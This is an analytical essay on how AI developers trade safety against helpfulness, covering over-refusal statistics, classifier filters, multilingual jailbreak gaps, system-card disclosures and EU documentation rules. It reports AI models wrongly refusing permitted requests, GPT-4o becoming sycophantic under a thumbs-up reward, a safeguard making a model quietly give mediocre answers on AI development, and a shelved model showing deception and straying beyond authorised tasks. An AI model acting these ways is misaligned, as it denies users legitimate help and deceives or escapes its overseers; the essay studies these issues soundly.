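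Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) makes a similar comparison for larger models, plotting safety violations against false refusals with a point for each data mix. The model with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than the one with 70 billion to be about as safe. A developer that estimates its frontier on a small model may therefore misjudge the frontier of the larger model it releases.

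### What extra safety data costs

Meta published an early example in *Llama 2* (2023), for which it trained versions of the model on increasing amounts of safety data. As the amount grew, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the helpfulness score stayed about the same.

However, Meta's researchers noticed while talking to the model that it had become more cautious, so they counted false refusals, which increased with the amount of safety data. False refusals remained rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Meta would have missed most of the increase if it had tested only ordinary prompts.

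The loss of helpfulness can be far larger. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only the hardest safety prompts reduced attack success on one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2.1%. But refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32%.

Some of this loss may come from how developers write the examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that only state a refusal with examples that only give reasons for not helping. With bare refusals, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 48% after 256 examples to 24% after 1,024. With reasons, the share was 71% at both sizes. After 1,024 examples, neither version complied with more than 3% of harmful requests. A developer that had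 tried only bare refusals would have found a steep trade-off and might have thought it was unavoidable.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They trained separate copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on two sets of 1,000 safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning. They then tested each version on three maths and science benchmarks and on 1,000 harmful questions.

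| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but also erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, and nearly half of that loss came from three problems on AIME, a 30-question maths contest. Training with SafeChain took about 15 minutes instead of 10, on eight high-end chips.

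The loss in accuracy varied between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost one point of accuracy on the science benchmark, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the same benchmark, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. For that model, as in run C, performance on one goal fell without any improvement on the other.

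Researchers have since looked for ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes another and defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from its level before safety training.

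That definition is easy to apply, but it compares the finished model with one that few companies would want to release. For s1.1-32B, the realistic choice was between the two safety datasets. A developer that picked DirectRefusal over SafeChain would have given up 24 points of accuracy to cut harmful answers by 30 points.

### The price of Anthropic's filters

Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read prompts and answers and block those that could help someone build, for example, a chemical weapon. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack was robust, but it would have been useless as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

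For an improved version of the filters, Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. On one set of everyday conversations, the filters could raise the refusal rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. This search scans the frontier between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, and it takes little compute because changing a threshold doesn't require retraining. The chosen version blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% is 19 conversations.

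*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs. The first follows the 2025 system. The second, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with its prompt. The third, the cascade, uses a filter that needs little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges for a second filter that needs more. The fourth, the production system, replaces the first filter with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

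| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade is better than the 2025 design and the exchange classifier in every column, though only barely in some. The production system costs an eighth as much as the cascade and had a lower breach rate, but it refuses about 140 more requests per million, so both are on the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues say the production system has the best trade-off. That is probably right for most purposes, but it is a judgement about how much the extra refusals matter.

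The breach rates are less certain than they look. Testers found one serious breach of the production system in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. If attempts are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and rewards had also changed since the first two rounds.

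How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. In the table, the baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own run of their version of the 2025 design, and refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all refusals, including any that were justified.

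### Safety in English and in West African languages

Safety can also differ between groups of users, if a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

These figures are weak evidence for a gap of that size. Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so a single prompt changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. The English prompts made the request bluntly, while the others placed it in a story or a cultural setting, which could lower refusals in any language. The program that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna also defines the loss of refusals as a proportion of the English rate, but the published values are simple differences.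 The formula gives a loss of 0.61 for Igala, not the published 0.55.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They gave six models the same 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers graded a sample of the answers. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba, and it gave harmful answers to 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba.

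Some other models appeared safer in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts in English and 11% in Yoruba. But the graders judged that it had understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts, and some of its answers merely repeated the question. Judged by attack success rate alone, this failure to understand would have looked like an improvement in safety.

Newer and larger models can have much smaller gaps. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, five of them West African, and in English translation. The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for handling harmful and harmless requests appropriately.

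| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, graded the answers and may have favoured Luna, although people checked a sample. Azime and colleagues also found that many answers failed to help only because they were garbled or incomplete, and they warn that counting these as refusals makes a model look safer than it is.

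Safety tests often cover less in low-resource languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They also cite a replication of an older experiment in which prompts translated into Swahili drew unsafe answers from a 2023-era model about 83% of the time. By 2026 single prompts mostly failed to draw unsafe answers, but longer conversations in low-resource languages still produced harmful answers roughly 42% to 71% of the time. A developer that tested only single prompts would wrongly conclude that it had closed the gap between languages.

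*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes closing the gap by using a classifier to flag harmful prompts and then pushing the model's internal state towards refusing. After this repair, the models also refused some harmless prompts that they had previously answered, and these tended to lie close to the classifier's dividing line.

### When a new method improves both

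In August 2025 OpenAI published a method that improved safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI's earlier models had learned to classify a request as acceptable or not, then either comply in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training that grades the answer instead. One reward model scores the answer's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product of the two scores.

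Suppose a user's request could serve a good or a bad purpose, and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A safe general overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to write overviews. An equally weighted average would have given the dangerous answer 0.45, not far below the refusal's 0.55.

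OpenAI trained two models meant to differ only in the type of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. It was also more helpful. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

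OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, though these differed in many other ways. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate would not show that improvement, because it counts every unsafe answer equally.

Some of the gain in helpfulness reflects how OpenAI defined it, because both the training and the automatic grader rewarded refusals that offered alternatives over bare ones. Individual users can also lose out. Asked a technical question about setting off fireworks, o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the specifics and recommended safety standards. A licensed pyrotechnician would have found o3 more useful. Still, reviewers using their own judgement preferred the new model overall, so much of the apparent conflict between safety and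 helpfulness came from the all-or-nothing training.

Other attempts have not avoided the trade-off. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across all the training methods tested, safer agents were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness at once only moved the agents to another point on the line.

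Yet the training data included examples from models that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. The simple strategy of gathering information and then giving the user clear options before acting usually got a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. Agents could therefore have done better than the line suggests, but none of the training the researchers tried achieved this.

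## What model cards and system cards disclose

A developer that has tested several versions of a model knows roughly what it gave up by choosing the one it released, but everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. Surveys of these publications have found few explanations of trade-offs. The long system cards of 2026 don't explain many either, but they contain enough results for a patient reader to infer some.

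### What surveys of the documents have found

Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled a list of 43 things that a model's documentation should cover, including "trade-offs made for competing design goals". They checked 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks and ten real model cards against the list.

None of the ten cards explained a trade-off. Puhlfürß and colleagues write that guidelines "often" discuss trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, but their table lists only six of the 26 guidelines and one of the three frameworks, IBM's FactSheets, as doing so. The original model card proposal is not among them, even though Mitchell and colleagues recommended explaining which errors a developer had prioritised, so some of these yes-or-no classifications could probably have been different.

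Ten cards is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding no explanations among them would be compatible with as many as 26% of all cards having one. Five came from a list of 22 cards that earlier studies had praised, which makes the lack of explanations a little more striking. The other five were for models among the 30 most popular in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The ten include cards for a speech recogniser and an image generator, but no system cards of the kind that leading companies now publish with each release.

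*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey that scores companies instead of individual documents. It rated 13 developers on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company discloses a particular fact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 first edition's average of 37.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 they relied on reports that the companies submitted, but in 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

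The new arrivals can't account for all of the decline, though. Wan and colleagues list six returning companies whose scores fell, by an average of 15.5 points: Mistral by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Tougher indicators could lower a company's score without any change in its behaviour, so the best evidence of a real decline is information that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its model's compute use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

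Training data and computing were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Those disclosures would contain evidence of a decision to hire annotators in more countries, or to spend the money on attack testing instead. The 2025 indicators also cover the instructions that companies give to data workers. Disclosure about human labour has been poor since the first edition in 2023, when all ten companies were opaque about it. Several of the companies that released new information on the subject in 2024 did so to clarify that they didn't use any.

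Companies shared more about test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better at the task.

### Trade-offs that show up in the results

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, shows that the model refused more malicious cyber requests than Sonnet 4.6 but also more harmless ones. Anthropic tested the model on 61 malicious requests related to hacking and 61 that were sensitive but permitted, such as analysing the output of an authorised security test. It ran each request ten times, with the model working as a coding agent, and published the scores next to those of four other Claude models.

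| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |

Anthropic calls the increase in wrongful refusals "slight" in one passage, but the share of permitted requests that the model failed to complete more than tripled, from 2.67% to 8.45%. The test had only 61 requests, however, so the change amounts to between three and four of them, and running each request ten times doesn't make the sample ten times as informative.

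The other rows suggest that Sonnet 5's losses were avoidable, since Opus 4.8 beat it on both measures. Opus models are more capable and more expensive, so Anthropic may not have been able to get the same result from a Sonnet model at a Sonnet price. But a customer who saw only the two Sonnet rows could easily conclude that nobody knew how to refuse more attacks without also refusing more legitimate work.

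In a larger test of single requests without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both goals. The share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 97.71% to 96.65%, mainly because its advice on reducing the harm from illegal drugs sometimes included specific doses. Wrongful refusals rose from 0.40% to 0.59%, mostly on questions about explosives, including safety procedures. A new release can be too lax on one subject and too strict on another, and the two overall rates don't show which users are affected.

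The same test shows how much Anthropic increased wrongful refusals after training by using a system prompt on its consumer site. As it did for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested each model both on the API (the interface for building other products on the model) without a system prompt and with the consumer site's prompt. The last column below divides the increase in wrongful refusals by the gain in safety, both in percentage points.

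| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Wrongful refusals | Refusals added per point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% → 98.29% | 0.40% → 0.99% | 1.02 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 0.37 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% | 0.31 |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% | 0.15 |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a site receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. At Sonnet 5's rates, the prompt would prevent about 26 harmful answers and cause 190 more wrongful refusals. An accurate calculation would require real traffic data, which Anthropic surely knows better than its readers do.

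The prompt has a larger effect in long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 63% of cases without the prompt and 90% with it. With the prompt, wrongful refusals of single requests on the subject rose from 0.15% to 0.45%. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to write similar instructions for their own products. If a company doesn't, its users get the model as it performed without the prompt, and they are unlikely to have read the system card.

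Extra caution can also lead to wrong answers. One standard test of social bias describes two people and asks, for instance, which of them was forgetful. When the text gave the answer, Sonnet 5 got it right 72.4% of the time, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it chose "cannot be determined" instead. On questions where that was the correct answer, accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.6%. Anthropic published all four figures and explained how the errors arose, but its discussion of the test doesn't identify the change in training that caused them.

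The cards disclose less about whether a model serves different groups equally well. Anthropic ran its tests of single harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but the main tables combine all seven languages, so they don't show whether Hindi speakers get less protection than English speakers. The tests also included none of the West African languages in which researchers have found large gaps.

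Anthropic checks whether its models treat opposing political views alike, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Another Claude model grades the responses, so the test can detect whether the tested model writes a weaker essay for one side than for the other, but it doesn't measure whether people on either side would find the essays fair.

### Annotators, weights, rejected versions and cost

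The Sonnet 5 card also covers how Anthropic made the model, but much more briefly. Its paragraph on crowd workers is almost identical to the one in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, published two months later. Both state a commitment to fair pay and safe working conditions, but omit how many workers there were, their countries, and how their time was divided.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who has reviewed many of these cards, found no meaningful differences between the summary of training in the model's card and the earlier ones. Text that stays the same from release to release can't reveal a decision made for one release. Between June and November, Anthropic could have doubled or halved the number of countries its annotators came from without having to change the summary.

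Anthropic's account of how it balances its goals is similarly general. According to both cards, the model underwent further training after pretraining to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. Neither card gives the proportions of helpfulness and safety data, the weights on different rewards, or the strength of any penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the 70/30 example showed, changing that penalty alone can almost eliminate an answer that 30% of annotators prefer.

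The cards do include some results from unreleased versions. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Sonnet 5, along with a "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual safeguards, for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst the model could do, but it would not show whether one of the snapshots refused fewer harmless requests, or treated some group of users better, than the version Anthropic released.

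Testing the helpful-only version also shows what safety training prevents. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, it met 50.8% of the criteria for success, while fully trained versions refused almost immediately. To show whether, and how much, safety training made the model worse at ordinary work, Anthropic would have to publish both versions' scores on that work as well. Even then, the comparison would be with a version that was never a serious candidate for release.

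Companies discuss cost mostly from the customer's point of view. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40 for the newer model. These prices help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show how much the company spent on annotators or whether it rejected a better safeguard because it was too expensive to run.

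OpenAI's cards have tended to be shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But length is a poor guide to what a card discloses about trade-offs. Anthropic, for example, could add another hundred pages of test results without naming any version it decided not to release.

### A choice described in part

The closest thing to a recorded trade-off in these cards is Anthropic's account of the cyber filters on Fable 5.1, for which it said it had chosen a wider safety margin. The filters let anyone search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic explains that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for examining a compiled program, but the filters block them too.

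Anthropic also compares the result with its other models. Fable 5.1's filters block much less of the defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They flagged every request in the test of harmful requests. But Anthropic scored each model with that model's own filters, so the comparison mixes differences between the filters with differences in their thresholds. If Fable 5.1's filters still caught every harmful request in the test at a narrower setting, the extra blocking would be harder to justify, although Anthropic could reply that real attackers are more inventive than the test's requests reflect.

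Publishing a table of which attacks succeeded at each setting would help attackers. Anthropic could give that table to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the rates of wrongful blocking, which would be of little use to attackers.

A company can also change the trade-off after publishing the card. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, so a biologist can learn little from it about what to expect. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch to reduce false alarms. The safeguards still blocked work with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as virology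 and toxicology.

A cut that large suggests either that most of the original blocks were doing little good or that Anthropic had become willing to accept more risk, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. The card for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but that passage doesn't make clear whether it means the June or August version.

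### GPT-4o and the extra reward signal

The fullest public account of how competing rewards shaped a model is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, because the model's behavior had embarrassed the company. In late April, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

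OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their weights shape how the model behaves. An update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

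Adding a reward signal can reverse what a model learns even if the original signal stays the same, and a small change in the new signal's weight can be enough. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal, which has a weight of 1, but 0.8 higher on a new signal based on thumbs-up data. If the new signal's weight is 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.04, so training still discourages it. At a weight of 0.3, the change is +0.04, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

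Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It relied on the results and later called that the wrong decision.

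The explanation contains nearly everything that was missing from the system cards: which signal OpenAI added, which goal suffered, what the evidence was and why the company went ahead. None of this was public beforehand. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. Flattery is easy to spot in conversation. If the new signal had instead made answers slightly worse for Yoruba speakers, far fewer people would have been able to complain, and OpenAI might never have written the post.

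### The safeguard that users would not see

Anthropic disclosed a more controversial choice in the original system card for Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, before anyone could have discovered it. The card described new limits on the model's usefulness for developing advanced language models, including work on training pipelines and specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that, unlike its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these limits "will not be visible to the user". A reader posted the passage on the forum Hacker News within an hour of the discussion opening there.

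The secrecy made the safeguard hard to detect from outside. When a model openly refuses, the user knows to try another tool. A user who gets a mediocre answer about a training pipeline can't easily tell whether the company arranged it or the model made a mistake, and may build something on the bad advice. An outsider could compare the model's work on language models with its work on similar engineering problems, but would have to suspect something first.

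Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting the model. Recent models could speed up AI development, and Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, so limiting the model would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules. The first reason concerns safety, but the second also protects Anthropic's business. The same safeguard would serve both purposes, so its existence doesn't show which mattered more to the people who approved it.

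After criticism, Anthropic amended the card on June 11. The new text described a safeguard that, much like the others, passes such requests to one of the company's Opus models. According to the detailed list of changes, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the first version of the safeguard, and deleted the word "further" from another passage to make clear that the new version no longer differed in kind from the other safeguards. It kept the concerns about the first version raised in its model welfare tests, which examine how a model regards its own circumstances, and labelled them as referring to that version.

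The system card worked well in this case. Anthropic disclosed what it was doing and why, people objected, and within two days the company described a less objectionable approach. But all of this depended on one sentence that Anthropic could have left out.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Developers rarely tell the public about a finished model they decided not to release. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

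This is the most valuable kind of choice claim because it concerns an option the company rejected. A company that delays a product in a competitive market also loses sales and publicity, so the decision is better evidence of its priorities than a statement that it takes safety seriously.

Still, Jain's statement describes only one side of the trade-off. To judge how much OpenAI gave up, an outsider would need to know how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, how strict the standard was and how far the model fell below it. A model that barely missed a strict standard would be described as falling short, just like one that badly missed a loose standard. It would also help to know how the company fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, and whether the fix made the model refuse more or cost more to run.

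The case may not be typical of rejected models, either, because journalists could ask about a named product with a planned release date. A checkpoint that OpenAI discarded halfway through training, because it was a little too cautious or served some users badly, would not have had a product name or release date.

### Will the cards get better or worse?

Companies may disclose less as the market grows, because details of data and training methods can help competitors and people who sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a company facing similar claims has little reason to publish a list of its sources. Among the six companies that the Index has scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but had fallen to last and second-to-last by 2025.

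But competition doesn't affect every company equally. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This probably explains some of the difference, because large customers often have to satisfy their own lawyers and regulators before they buy, and they can demand details, such as the annotation budget, that individual chatbot users can't.

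Embarrassment also prompts some disclosure. When the Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. Laws could change this. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher, but mainly on matters such as usage policies rather than on how they build their models.

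System cards will probably keep getting longer and include more test results, but still contain little information about data, labour and rejected options. Customers and reviewers compare test results, so a company that omits a popular test seems to be hiding something, but hardly anyone asks how many countries the annotators came from. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where it is poorest, and nothing in the 2026 cards suggests they were wrong about training.

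Critics may also discourage disclosure by concentrating on the companies that disclose the most. Suppose a company loses one unit of goodwill when it is criticized for something it disclosed, and three when it is criticized for a secret that someone uncovered. The company then does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. The chance could be much lower for a hidden safeguard whose effects look like ordinary mediocre performance.

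Critics were right to object to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and withholding criticism to reward Anthropic's honesty would have made the disclosure pointless. Penalizing companies for silence is more useful. The Index does this by giving a company no credit for a fact it doesn't disclose, whether or not the fact is flattering. Customers and journalists could do the same by asking every developer whether it uses safeguards that its users can't see, and by reporting which developers don't answer.

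## What a record of trade-offs should contain

Companies have no standard form for explaining a trade-off properly. Model cards and system cards have room for the released model's test results, but not for the versions the company rejected or its reasons for rejecting them. Researchers have proposed several formats that come closer. European law already requires some developers to write down the reasons for their main design choices, but not to publish them.

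### What researchers have proposed

Sahoo and colleagues argue from their trilemma that every developer has to relax a requirement on representativeness, robustness or cost. They want teams to document and ethically justify this choice before training starts. A team could relax representativeness by covering about 30 core values, such as human rights, instead of around a million cultural preferences. It could relax robustness by defending against 100 or so realistic scenarios instead of every conceivable one. For uses such as medical diagnosis, it could instead accept enormous costs.

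Recording a trade-off before training makes it harder to invent a flattering reason for it later. But "we relaxed representativeness" would describe both a developer that hired annotators in 40 countries and narrowly missed its target and one that hired only in California. It also implies that the developer had to give something up, which may be false because the trilemma is unproven. The best evidence of whether it had to is how other versions of the model scored.

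Sahoo and colleagues also call for mandatory disclosure of the estimated error in representing each demographic group, certified robustness against specified attackers, and how the developer divided its alignment budget. The budget would be the easiest to report and would show whether the money went to annotators in more countries or to people hired to attack the model. Error figures for each group would reveal differences that the average in the paper's definition hides.

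Certified robustness is less realistic for a chatbot. Researchers can prove how some models will respond to narrowly defined changes in their inputs, but an attacker can write anything to a chatbot, so its developer has to rely on tests. If the developer tries 2,000 attacks and they all fail, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of similar attacks would succeed, but it has learned little about attacks nobody has thought of yet. It would be more honest to report the kind of attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes than to claim certified robustness.

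Other formats focus on the system the developer built. Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 for systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers would record what a system optimises for and why, then update the report as the system changes. IBM's FactSheets resemble manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. They were the only documentation framework that Puhlfürß and colleagues credited with covering trade-offs.

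Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had any safety-specific fields, and the more popular models were no better documented than the others.

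The safety card template has fields for whether people or other AI models supplied the feedback at each stage of training, and for the size of the jailbreak test and its success rate. It also has a section for what the developer did not test, which any record of trade-offs should include. It has no field for rejected versions, the annotators' backgrounds or wrongful refusals, so a model that refused far too many harmless requests could still have an impressive safety card.

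Software engineers already have a format for recording choices, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record is a short text file about one decision, such as which database to use. It describes the circumstances, the decision and the likely consequences, and many teams add the options they rejected. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded instead of deleting it. A similar record for a language model would also need test scores, because nobody can tell from a description of a training run how the resulting model would behave.

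### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their decisions about "any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the AI Act's requirements. Those requirements include data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also document their key design choices and the rationale for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how accurate it is for specific groups of people. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

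The trade-off clause would cover a decision to accept lower accuracy for one group in return for better resistance to attack, since the Act has requirements on both. It might not cover a decision to refuse more harmless requests to avoid the expense of a more precise filter.

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing EU product legislation. A hiring tool that goes on sale before its deadline will be exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, but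 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

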